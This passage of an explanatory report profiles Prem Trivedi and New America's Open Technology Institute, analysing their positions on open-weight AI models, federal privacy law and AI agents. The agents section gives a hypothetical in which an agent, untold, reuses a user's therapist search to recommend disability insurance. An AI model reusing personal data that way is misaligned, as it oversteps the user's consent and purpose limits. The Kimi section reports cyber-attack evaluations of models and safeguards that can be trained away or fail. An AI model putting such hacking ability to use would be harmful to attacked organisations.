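# Prem Trivedi on AI accountability and privacy policy at New America

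## Who is Prem Trivedi, and what does the Open Technology Institute do?

Prem M. Trivedi is an American technology lawyer who directs the Open Technology Institute (OTI), the technology policy program of New America, a nonprofit think tank in Washington. He worked on privacy and surveillance law before turning to artificial intelligence. Most of what he and OTI have published on AI is testimony, regulatory filings, policy briefs and press statements, short documents aimed at pending decisions by Congress, courts or agencies.

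### From surveillance oversight to OTI

The fullest published account of Trivedi's career is *Prem M. Trivedi*, his profile as a senior fellow in the Tech, Law, & Security Program at American University Washington College of Law. He studied at Columbia and then at Harvard Law School. Much of his early work concerned India, where he joined a Hyderabad nonprofit's political reform projects, studied student politics as a Fulbright scholar and researched military doctrine. He also consulted for the World Bank and worked on international arbitration at a global law firm.

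Before joining Facebook, Trivedi was a counselor and attorney-advisor at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. The board reviews the government's counterterrorism programs and advises on whether they adequately protect privacy and civil liberties. Its work covers Section 702, the part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that allows warrantless collection of the communications of foreigners abroad. The board can read classified material and publish its findings, but it cannot stop a program.

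From December 2018 to February 2022, Trivedi was a public policy advisor at Meta, called Facebook until October 2021. He helped develop the company's privacy priorities and advised its teams on building products that protect privacy. The job is relevant here because Meta later became the best-known American publisher of open AI models, the subject of a 2024 OTI filing. Meta released the first of its Llama language models in February 2023, a year after he left.

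Besides holding the American University fellowship, he teaches a course at Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service that combines technology policy and law with political theory. Neither the American University profile nor Tech Policy Press' *Prem Trivedi* gives the date he joined OTI. He was policy director by May 8, 2024, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee; *Statement of Prem M. Trivedi* (Trivedi, 2024) lists that as his title.

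OTI announced Trivedi as its director in September 2025, around its fifteenth-anniversary event, and he wrote on Bluesky that he was "thrilled to step into this role." He took over from Lilian Coral, who remains New America's vice president for technology and democracy. In April 2026, the think tank's staff directory, *Who We Are*, still listed him as director.

### What OTI is, and what "open" means

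Sascha Meinrath founded OTI in 2009 with a staff made up mainly of technologists. Their projects included Commotion, software for mesh networks, in which neighboring devices relay one another's traffic so that a community can run its own wireless network. Groups in Brooklyn, Detroit and Dharamshala, India, used it. According to OTI's anniversary report, *Open Technology Institute at 15* (Open Technology Institute, 2025), the work moved after 2014 from writing software to policy advocacy, under the directors Alan Davidson and then Kevin Bankston. Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance by the National Security Agency pushed OTI further toward policy work.

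Davidson later ran the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, from 2022 to January 2025. During that time, OTI and others submitted comments to NTIA on open AI models.

The launch announcement, carried by the Benton Institute as *New America Foundation Launches Open Technology Institute*, promised a hub of "impartial research." OTI now describes its work since 2014 as policy development and "direct advocacy," which fits its filings better. Its staff still pairs technologists with policy specialists, which probably makes its technical explanations better than those of many advocacy groups. But an OTI filing argues for an outcome, so it deserves the scrutiny a reader would give a lawyer's brief.

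The "open" in OTI's name refers to hardware and software that people can access, experiment with and adapt to their own needs. Open-source software is the clearest example. OTI also applies the word to communication free from censorship, and to an internet on which users, not "corporate gatekeepers," decide where they go. Its mission statement includes protecting users' data as well as access, so "open" does not mean that personal data should circulate freely.

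In 2025 OTI named openness as the first of five tracks for its future work and applied the idea to AI, where it wants shared training data, access to computing power and technical standards that let different systems work together. OTI held a general view about openness long before anyone asked it about AI models. Its position on those models extends that view to a new technology, which makes the position consistent but also largely predictable.

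### How such a group tries to change policy

OTI has few formal powers. It answers agencies' requests for comment, organizes coalition letters, briefs congressional staff, publishes research, issues press statements and sometimes goes to court. In 2021, for example, it led a coalition of civil rights and technology groups in a statement on police use of face recognition. OTI credits that statement with the reintroduction of a bill for a moratorium and a House hearing, which are meaningful results for a statement but far short of a law.

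OTI used several of these methods in a dispute over a Texas law that required certain websites to verify their visitors' ages. It had published an analysis of age verification, which lawyers cited in several outside briefs when the challenge, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, reached the Supreme Court. Project Syndicate's *Prem Trivedi* lists a January 2025 commentary in which Trivedi and Coral argued that the Court should overturn the law. The Court upheld it that June. OTI put out a statement in Trivedi's name saying that the decision endangered Americans' privacy and security. It then published a brief on how to carry out age checks with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a person prove one fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else.

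OTI's long campaign for net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, had similar results in court. OTI sued when the first Trump administration repealed the rule. In 2019, the court declined to restore it but left states free to write their own rules. OTI later joined the defense of a new federal rule, which the Sixth Circuit struck down in early 2025.

OTI's clearest success is a standard price label for broadband, modeled on the nutrition label, which it proposed in 2009. The Federal Communications Commission adopted the label in 2016, the Trump administration abandoned it, Congress wrote it into law in 2021, and customers first saw it in 2024.

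These accounts of influence come from OTI's own anniversary report, addressed to "friends and colleagues," so they deserve some skepticism. The report also says that NTIA's July 2024 report on open models "included OTI's recommendations." This doesn't show that OTI changed anyone's mind, since an agency often hears the same recommendation from many commenters and may have favored it already.

The Open Technology Institute (OTI) reports in *Data Matters* (2025), a review of the year's work, that its most successful piece of content was an online quiz about which personal data the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, could see. About 5,400 people completed the quiz, a small audience by the standards of a news site. OTI has a better chance of affecting policy through the few hundred officials, staff members and judges' clerks who handle a given question.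 It reports that government analysts kept its guide to privacy-enhancing technology open in a browser tab while drafting data policies.

### Who pays for it

In its anniversary report, OTI thanks everyone who has supported its programs over the years. The list includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Twitter, Uber, Facebook and Meta (listed separately), and the broadband companies Comcast, Charter and T-Mobile. It also includes the US State Department, many foundations, and Yoti, which sells age-verification technology. OTI gives no dates or amounts, so the list doesn't show whether any technology company was funding OTI while it worked on AI.

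In April 2021, the Ford Foundation approved $600,000 in core support for OTI for the year starting that September. In March 2025, it approved another $250,000 for New America to work on data governance and an "open, privacy-protective, and secure internet." New America's *Our Funders* lists Google, the Ford and Gates foundations, and Open Society among the donors of $1 million or more in 2026, but those totals are for the whole think tank, not OTI alone.

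### Models, weights and requests for comment

A *foundation model* is a large AI model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. The same model might summarize medical notes for a hospital and write software for a bank. Training these models takes enormous data sets, and in his 2024 testimony Trivedi warned that the race to acquire more data was adding to the pressure on privacy and security.

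Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's *weights*. A computer turns a user's request into numbers, runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights, and converts the result into the next piece of an answer. The weights start out close to random. Software compares the model's predictions with real data, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Whatever the model has learned is in the weights, so anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model.

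This is why publishing the weights matters so much. A company that keeps them on its own servers can monitor use, refuse some requests and shut the service down. If it publishes them, other people can study the model, adapt it and run it without sending their data to the company. They can also train away its safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies.

NTIA took up the question of open models through a *request for comment*. An agency opens one by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, with a set of questions and a deadline. Anyone may reply, including companies, professors and groups like OTI, and the agency normally posts the replies publicly. If the agency is writing a binding rule, it must respond to significant objections, and a court can throw out the rule if it doesn't. If the agency is writing a report, as NTIA was on open models,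 it can ignore a comment without legal consequence, so a comment has to persuade the agency to have any effect.

The United States has federal privacy laws for particular fields, including health, finance and education, but no comprehensive one. Trivedi told the Senate in May 2024 that such a law was "conspicuously absent." The European Union, Brazil and India all have one. American companies mostly rely on notice and consent, in which the company publishes a privacy policy and the user clicks "agree," usually without having read it. A bipartisan draft of a comprehensive law, the American Privacy Rights Act, was before Congress when Trivedi spoke, but it did not become law. In September 2025, OTI was still describing comprehensive federal legislation as "elusive."

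### Which views are his

Trivedi's testimony is the most formal text he signed alone. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Strengthening Data Security to Protect Consumers* (2024) records that he gave it at a hearing on data security, alongside witnesses from the Identity Theft Resource Center, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the Security Industry Association. It is good evidence of his views on privacy law but rather thin evidence of his views on AI, which he treats mainly as another reason to pass a privacy law. To show that companies already accept limits on data collection, he cites the published privacy principles of Google and Meta, his former employer.

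His other signed work has co-authors. Besides the commentary with Coral, he wrote a *Foreign Policy* article in September 2025 with his OTI colleague Sydney Saubestre about "data theater," their term for officials bending or suppressing statistics to serve those in power. That November, he wrote a brief on AI agents with Matt Steinberg, a former OTI policy fellow. Readers can attribute the conclusions of these pieces to him, but not any particular sentence.

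Press statements are weaker evidence. OTI quoted Trivedi in May 2025 opposing the App Store Accountability Act, a bill that would make app stores check ages, and again after the Texas decision. He put his name to those positions, but a press quotation is only a few lines long and seldom deals with the best objection. Other OTI statements and filings give the institution's position. As director, he has been responsible for that output since September 2025, but he did not necessarily write it.

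Trivedi's social media adds little evidence of his own views. Of 25 items on his Bluesky account between April and December 2025, 20 were reposts of other people, including two about Congress's attempt to block state AI laws. A repost may mean agreement or only interest, so it can't be treated as his own statement.

In the texts he signed, Trivedi calls for a comprehensive federal privacy law built on data minimization, under which companies may collect and keep only the data they need to provide a product or service. He and Steinberg want specific privacy and security protections for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks by using other software on a person's behalf. He opposes age-verification mandates like the one in Texas. OTI supports keeping open AI models available and pushes for tighter limits on government surveillance.

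## Should open AI models face stricter rules than closed ones?

Trivedi and Nat Meysenburg, his colleague at New America's Open Technology Institute (OTI), argued that a developer should not face heavier duties for publishing its model's weights (Trivedi and Meysenburg, 2024). Their filing, *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, dated March 27, 2024, is the fullest account of Trivedi's views on open models. They wrote it on OTI's behalf for a public consultation run by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, which received 332 comments. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had told the department to consult the public about open models and recommend a policy.

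### A gradient of openness

Trivedi and Meysenburg begin with what "open" means. A developer can publish a model's code, its weights, a license to use them, information about the training data and methods, and information about harm the model might do in use. Most developers publish some of these and withhold the rest, so models fall along a "gradient of openness," and a company can claim the reputation of open source while releasing very little. The filing illustrates the gradient with four rows, from most open to most closed.

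| What the developer makes public | Examples in the filing |
|---|---|
| Code, weights, and information about training inputs and downstream effects | Mixtral, LLaMA |
| Code, but no weights and no information about sources or training | Grok |
| Access to the model and some information about inputs and effects, but neither code nor weights | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Perhaps nothing, with access limited to the company itself | Many companies' internal systems, such as warehouse management |

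The paper concludes that lawmakers should write common rules for all foundation models, because a law with special duties for "open" models would depend on a term whose meaning people will keep disputing.

This argument works better against the word "open" than against the narrower rule NTIA was considering. NTIA had asked about models with widely available weights, and it is usually clear whether a stranger can download a model's weights. Some cases are harder to classify, such as weights that go only to vetted researchers. But people worry most that nobody can recall a published model, and that depends on whether the weights are public, whatever else the developer discloses. Congress could write a rule about downloadable weights without defining "open".

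The examples in the top two rows are not very accurate. The table lists Grok-1 as having open code and closed weights, but xAI published both together. On March 17, ten days before the filing, xAI announced in *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) that it was releasing the model's weights and architecture under Apache 2.0, a license that lets anyone use and change them. The mistake might have arisen because xAI released the raw model, without the tuning that makes a chatbot. The rest of the entry is right. Willison (2024) noted in *Grok-1 code and model weights release* that xAI had disclosed almost nothing about the training data.

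LLaMA and Mixtral have the opposite problem. None of their releases described here clearly belongs in a row defined by transparency about inputs. Meta's February 2023 paper on the first LLaMA listed the model's data sources, but Meta offered the weights only to approved researchers. When it released Llama 2 more widely that July, it described the data only in general terms. The French company Mistral published Mixtral's weights that December without identifying the data sets behind them. Elsewhere in the filing, Trivedi and Meysenburg themselves call LLaMA "not quite open source, depending on one's perspective."

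They add in a footnote that regulators shouldn't rely on such distinctions because Mixtral and LLaMA are hard to classify. That's fair, and their own errors support it. The errors also show how easily people assume that a company that releases its model weights has been open about everything else.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risks?

Trivedi and Meysenburg compare benefits and risks across five policy aims: cybersecurity, foreign policy, public accountability, economic health and community control. They find that the benefits are larger overall. Most of their evidence comes from open-source software. Outside researchers can find flaws in public code and submit fixes, and the Defense Department uses open-source components in its cyber and weapons systems. A Harvard Business School study put the value of open-source software at $8 trillion. Free programming tools let people learn to code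 on equipment worth less than $100.

How much of this carries over to AI is uncertain. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers (2024) accepted that open-weight models bring some of the same benefits but pointed to "important distinctions." An obvious one is that a programmer can read and fix a faulty line of code, while a model's weights are billions of numbers with no readable lines. Another is the cost of running a model. Willison estimated that running Grok-1 took about 320 gigabytes of video memory, far more than a home computer has. Trivedi and Meysenburg concede that open models will struggle to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply computing power and specialized chips.

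They also hold harms and benefits to different standards of evidence. They reasonably want critics to identify "measurable and foreseeable harms," but they accept much looser evidence of benefits, including the hope that open models will "theoretically" push closed developers to disclose more. Their claim that benefits outweigh risks was a defensible judgment in early 2024, but the filing doesn't demonstrate it.

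The accountability argument concerns *contestability*, a person's ability to challenge a decision that an automated system has made about them. If a government agency uses a model to help decide who receives a disability benefit, an applicant it turns down may need to know what criteria it applied, what data the developer used and how well the system works for people in similar circumstances. Trivedi and Meysenburg cite work by Susan Landau, James Dempsey and colleagues, who found that documentation might be enough in some cases, while in others experts would have to examine the code and data. More open systems generally make such scrutiny easier.

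Publishing weights alone doesn't help the applicant much, as the filing acknowledges. The weights don't explain the model's output or show how the agency used it. NTIA later took a similar view, that outsiders need the weights for most useful testing but also need things such as data and code for a thorough examination. A closed model with good documentation could therefore be easier to challenge than an open one with none. So the accountability argument mainly supports disclosure rules for all developers, and only weakly supports leaving published weights unrestricted.

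### Marginal risk and how to measure it

The filing's test for regulation is *marginal risk*, the risk that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or existing tools. Under this test, someone who fears that open models will spread disinformation should compare them with the closed image generator DALL-E 3 and with Photoshop. The idea was popular in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) also urged it. Alan Davidson, then NTIA's head, had endorsed both marginal risk and the "gradient of openness" in a speech five days before the filing, so the agency already agreed with Trivedi and Meysenburg on these points.

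Trivedi and Meysenburg accept that at least one harm passes the test. People use open image models based on Stable Diffusion to produce child sexual abuse material. The filing cites a 2023 paper in which David Thiel and colleagues warned that realistic fakes could overwhelm investigators, who would also have to work out whether each victim was a real child. Trivedi and Meysenburg call these harms grave and say nobody has a decisive solution.

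NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) reached the same conclusion about this harm. The company behind a closed model can more easily block such requests. Yet none of the filing's recommendations addresses the problem directly, which is a serious gap because the problem meets the filing's own standard. Requiring both open and closed developers to screen training data could help a little, since Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data included known abuse images. But it would not stop people from retraining a model built on screened data to generate abuse images.

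Trivedi and Meysenburg also argue against measuring a model's risk by the computing power used to train it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold misses capable newer models. Malicious developers can also stop just below the threshold, and malicious users can look for powerful models under it, which may have fewer safeguards.

Later evidence supports the filing. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million parameters, far below the "tens of billions" in the executive order's definition of a dangerous model. NTIA also noted that a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. Both examples concern a model's size rather than the computation used to train it, but they show how quickly a numerical cutoff goes out of date. NTIA still considered such numbers useful for a first look at which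 models deserve scrutiny. The filing is compatible with that use, since it objects to measures based "solely" on computing power, but it doesn't propose a replacement.

### The common baseline

Trivedi and Meysenburg end with four recommendations:

1. Agencies should study the marginal risk of open models and describe observable harms precisely.
2. Policymakers should set a common baseline of requirements for all foundation models, rather than heavier burdens for certain open ones.
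3. Before acting on a security risk, the government should weigh its other foreign policy aims, such as working with allies and competing with China.
4. Any new rules on legal liability for insecure software should preserve the incentive to develop open models.

The second is central to the filing but has little detail. The filing calls for developers to disclose what went into their models and what effects the models have, and says highly prescriptive rules would be premature. The liability recommendation also fits awkwardly with the baseline, because it asks for special attention to open models when that would help them.

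Whether a common baseline protects open models depends on what lawmakers put in it. If the law required every developer to publish a summary of its training data, both open and closed developers could comply. If it required every developer to cut off users who plan cyberattacks, only a company that kept its model on its own servers could comply, so the rule would amount to a ban on publishing weights.

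### NTIA's conclusion and the case for holding weights back

In its report of July 30, 2024, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from similar models with closed weights, the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and the risk from weights already in circulation. Given the evidence then available, NTIA neither recommended restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. It also suggested auditing the most advanced closed models, because open ones would probably have the same abilities within months or years.

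OTI responded the same day with a statement in Trivedi's name, *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (Open Technology Institute, 2024). He welcomed the focus on marginal risk and NTIA's finding that restrictions were "not currently warranted." The report was more cautious than his statement suggests. He didn't mention that NTIA had kept the option of restricting future models, or that it had declined to decide whether the benefits of open models outweighed the risks overall. The filing had concluded that they did.

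Other commenters took firmer positions. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, opposed any restrictions on open models. Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) asked the government to get better at predicting when highly capable AI would arrive, and to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

Trivedi and Meysenburg don't mention the Center for AI Policy, but their filing contains a reply to it. They would ask how the government would identify a high-risk model, given that computing power is a poor guide and predictions of harm are often vague. They would add that hostile governments can train their own models and already misuse closed ones, while restrictions would reduce research and competition in the United States. This is a good case against broad restrictions, but a weaker one against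 a narrow rule for a model that has shown a dangerous ability in testing, since the risk has then been identified with the precision they ask for.

They also don't address timing. NTIA warned that evidence of a risk might appear only after developers had released the models responsible. A company can't recall published weights, so by the time the evidence appears, it may be too late to act. This is probably the strongest reason to treat the publication of weights as a special decision, even if the same rules otherwise apply to open and closed models.

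### What the filing got wrong about China

The foreign policy argument has aged worst. Trivedi and Meysenburg wrote that the Chinese government did not want to use open American models, because it feared hidden security flaws and could not control the models as tightly as it wished. They also thought the United States would further isolate China and Russia by joining other democracies in supporting open models.

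In June 2024, about three months after the filing, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on an early version of Llama. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Chinese army's main research academy. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) also found a paper by researchers at a state aviation company who had used Llama 2 to work on electronic warfare, and another paper on uses in policing. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Meta could do little to enforce it.

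These papers don't show that Llama gave the Chinese military much. The ChatBIT team added only 100,000 military dialogue records, and Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president, questioned what so little data could achieve, so the marginal risk may have been small. But Trivedi and Meysenburg had cited China's supposed reluctance as a reason to think the threat was overstated, and researchers in its military establishment showed no such reluctance.

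The prediction about isolation was even less accurate. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Beijing Municipal Government promoted it to English-speaking readers in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match earlier scores by the best closed ones. On December 3, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Chinese companies have used openness to win users abroad, and the worry about hidden flaws now concerns their models. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* includes a warning that organizations adopting such models "might not know what's in there."

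The filing was right that China could train powerful models of its own. Trivedi and Meysenburg also warned that if the United States stifled open models, countries that allowed them would gain an advantage. China did gain one, but American regulation is an unlikely explanation because NTIA had recommended against restrictions. Commercial incentives probably mattered more. Moonshot can give away its model's weights and still sell subscriptions and access to the model on its own servers.

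Publishing weights also doesn't mean that the Chinese state has given up control. In October 2026, it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find software flaws, Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

The Kimi models also support the idea that openness is a gradient. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Moonshot had attached a restrictive license to K3. K3.1 Pro is much easier to download than to run. Its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The filing describes local groups adapting AI to their own needs, which may work with smaller models, but few communities could run K3.1 Pro.

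### Kimi and the marginal-risk test

Moonshot made its own marginal-risk argument when it announced K3.1 Pro, saying it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." Its engineers had noticed the model getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how they removed security-related data from two stages of training and measured the effect. On an internal test of writing working attacks on real software, the released model solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version without this filtering.

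This shows that developers can reduce a specific danger before they publish weights, the kind of targeted step the filing favors. But the reduction was modest, and K3.1 Pro still did better on the test than its predecessor. Moonshot argues in its defense that closed models available for at least three months are stronger.

It is harder to say whether that comparison is the right one. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined the earlier Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, all of them closed. Compared with those models, it added nothing new. But GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such tasks, reached only step 11, so Kimi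 K3 did add risk under NTIA's third condition, which compares a new model with weights already in circulation.

The comparison is also harder to interpret because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal may find a weaker model more useful if the stronger ones refuse to help.

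The time to prepare for such models is also getting shorter. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Marginal risk is still a useful test, but policymakers have to choose what to compare a model with. The filing allows comparison with either closed models or existing tools, and doesn't explain what to do when the results differ. A common baseline also still makes sense, in a more demanding form than Trivedi and Meysenburg described. Every developer of a highly capable model could face the same tests before release. A bad result should still count more against a company that plans to publish the weights, because the company can't fix the copies after release.

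## What should privacy law require of AI systems and agents?

Trivedi wants a general privacy law that covers AI, rather than separate privacy rules for AI companies. In his May 2024 Senate testimony, he called a baseline federal standard "foundational" to regulating AI because developers are racing to collect training data. In November 2025, he and Matt Steinberg addressed the harder problem of AI agents that carry personal data from one service to another.

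### Limits on training data

The main restriction Trivedi proposed was data minimization, which limits companies to the data they need. In his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, he also allowed a few other purposes, such as security and fraud prevention. He wanted the rule to cover how companies use and share data, as well as what they collect and keep.

His main example was web tracking. A popular news site may run code from dozens of outside companies, each of which can track visitors. A company whose code runs on many sites can link those visits into a history, which data brokers may sell to insurers, credit bureaus or governments. Visitors can't realistically investigate all of these companies, and reading every privacy policy they encounter in a year would take hundreds of hours. Minimization puts the burden of protecting privacy on the companies instead. It also limits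 the damage from a breach, since "hackers cannot steal data that companies do not have."

The rule is harder to apply to AI training. A strict version would probably stop an email provider from training a chatbot on its customers' messages, because it doesn't need to do that to deliver them. But if the product is a general-purpose model, the developer can argue that almost any text is necessary, because more data tends to make the model better. Trivedi didn't explain how a regulator should answer that argument. He made a good case for protecting data that people gave a company for some other reason, but that case applies much less clearly to text that developers copy from the public web.

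He did see the danger of leaving the judgment to companies. When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked what the United States could learn from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, Trivedi answered that it had "probably not been strong enough on data minimization" and arguably deferred too much to companies about what the term meant (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024). Senator Peter Welch later pressed him on what a national standard would require of a small business. He said it should be "strong and flexible," with some basic requirements for everyone, and offered to follow up on the details. Those details matter because a flexible standard can easily give companies the same discretion he criticized in the GDPR.

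### The federal privacy bills

The American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), the draft before Congress in 2024, was close to what Trivedi wanted. In the Open Technology Institute's *OTI Welcomes the New Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2024), senior policy analyst David Morar praised the bill's data minimization rules, civil rights protections and private right of action.

A *private right of action* lets people sue a company that breaks the law, instead of waiting for a regulator to act. Supporters think companies will take a law more seriously if the people it protects can enforce it. Opponents expect lawsuits over technical violations. At the Senate hearing, Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association said 88% of the lawsuits under an Illinois law on biometric data concerned time clocks that identify workers by their biometrics, with no allegation of actual harm. Trivedi didn't respond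 to this objection. He left the right to sue out of his list of APRA's merits at the hearing, though he said the list was incomplete.

Privacy bills also differ on *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal floor lets states keep stricter rules, while a ceiling overrides them. Trivedi asked for a national "baseline," which sounds like a floor, and a "uniform" standard, which sounds like a ceiling. He told the senators that the patchwork of state laws was especially hard on small companies, but he didn't say which stronger state protections he would give up to end it. His specific objection to APRA's preemption came from a worry that the bill would weaken the Federal Communications Commission's power to police internet providers' privacy practices.

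OTI's support for APRA depended on the bill's civil rights provisions. In June 2024, the House Energy and Commerce Committee circulated a version without the section on civil rights and algorithms. That version also dropped a requirement for impact assessments and design evaluations of algorithms, according to Axios' *What's changed in the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). OTI signed The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024), which urged the committee not to advance the bill unless it restored the civil rights provisions. The signers argued that companies use personal data to decide who gets a job or a mortgage, so a privacy law without civil rights protections would miss the most serious abuses. The letter strongly suggests that OTI wanted algorithmic audits in the bill, but it doesn't show who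 OTI thinks should carry them out or what they should test, and Trivedi did not sign it personally.

The committee canceled its vote on the bill two days later. The law firm Akin Gump, in *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* (2024), attributed the cancellation to Republican opposition to the private right of action.

House Republicans introduced their own bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. It would let people see, correct, delete and transfer their data and opt out of targeted advertising, and it includes data minimization requirements, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act* (2026). But it would fully preempt state privacy laws. The think tank ITIF, in *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), welcomed preemption as a way to reduce compliance costs and supported the bill's lack of a private right of action.

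Fitzgerald (2026), testifying before the House for the privacy advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), said the bill's standard was weaker than the weakest state law. She argued that combining weak rules with broad preemption would be worse than having no federal law. Null, in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, argues that the bill's exemption for data that companies process for "internal research" to develop or improve a product covers all AI training. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, but developers would have a strong argument for Null's reading. If Null is right, the bill would not address the problem Trivedi raised in 2024.

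Statements on the SECURE Data Act from Trivedi or OTI are hard to find. The bill falls short of the standards they applied to APRA, at least on the right to sue. In *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, Kerry (2026) thought the bill would make a bipartisan agreement harder. In September, experts told Quinlan (2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*) that Congress would almost certainly not pass a comprehensive privacy law that year. States have continued to pass their own laws, and new ones in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama take effect in 2027.

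### What regulators could do without a new law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against a business practice as "unfair" if it shows that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. In February 2026, Trivedi, his colleague Sydney Saubestre and EPIC's John Davisson signed *On Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data-Driven Economy*, from the Open Technology Institute and EPIC. They argued that the FTC too often looks only for lost money or physical harm. They would also count loss of control over personal data, unexpected reuse of it, damage to reputation and the discouragement of free speech.

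The three signers also reject the idea that people who click "agree" have shown they don't value their privacy. Nobody can predict how companies will later combine the data or what they will infer from it, and refusing often means losing access to a service. This argument is persuasive and would help the FTC address harms that are small for each person but large in total. But the list of harms is so broad that almost any use of data could injure someone. The FTC would then have to rely on weighing harms against benefits, and the signers urge it to quantify privacy losses but don't propose a method.

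Trivedi has been more cautious about creating a new regulator. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, proposed a Digital Platform Commission to oversee large online platforms. At an April 2025 panel on the proposal, he said he was "genuinely compelled" by parts of it and concerned about others. New America's *Building a Better Big Tech Mouse Trap* (2025) notes that he was speaking for himself. He wanted the plan to explicitly address privacy, content moderation and algorithmic fairness. He also warned that even with a strong new commission, Congress would need to clarify and expand the FTC's powers over privacy and cybersecurity.

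### How an agent remembers

Steinberg and Trivedi turned to agents in New America's *AI Agents and Memory*, one of seven winners listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *16th Annual Privacy Papers for Policymakers*. An agent consists of a language model and the software around it. When a user gives the agent a goal, a program called the orchestrator uses the model to break the goal into steps and choose a tool for each one, such as a calendar or a booking site. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives agents a standard way to connect to these tools. Each tool lists the actions it offers, and the agent picks one, sends a request in the standard format and gets back a result. The agent may then save some of what it has learned in its memory for later tasks.

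Steinberg and Trivedi helpfully compare MCP to USB-C, the universal plug, but elsewhere they blame MCP for what the systems it connects do. They write that MCP distributes memory across tools and breaks end-to-end encryption, which keeps everyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message. But MCP mostly carries requests and results. The company behind the agent usually decides what to remember, and any agent that reads a decrypted message can see its contents, with or without MCP. This matters for regulation because an identifiable company is usually responsible for the memory.

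In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to find a physical therapist. The user later applies for disability accommodations, and the agent, without being told to, uses the earlier search to recommend insurance coverage. This reuse is hard to reconcile with three principles of privacy law.

The user may have agreed to connect a calendar, a map and a health care app, but never consented to having a search for a therapist affect a disability application. The agent also breaks *purpose limitation*, the rule that a company may use data only for the specific purpose it gave when collecting the data, because it got the information to find a therapist and used it to recommend insurance. Keeping the information conflicts with data minimization, since the agent no longer needs most of what it learned from the search once the user has found a therapist. The agent keeps it because it might be useful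 someday, and almost any later task can seem to justify that. The agent could also be wrong about what the search means, since the user may have recovered or been looking for a therapist for a parent.

Steinberg and Trivedi seem too pessimistic in concluding that agents make it "nearly impossible" to define purposes in advance, because the user's instruction can define the purpose. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose that the law limit an agent to the data and access it needs to complete an instruction. The agent in the example would then have to ask before using the therapist search for anything else. Steinberg and Trivedi themselves recommend attaching a purpose to each piece of data and checking it every time the agent uses the data. In practice, though, if an agent keeps asking for permission, its user will soon start clicking "yes"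 without reading.

### Visibility, safeguards and portable memory

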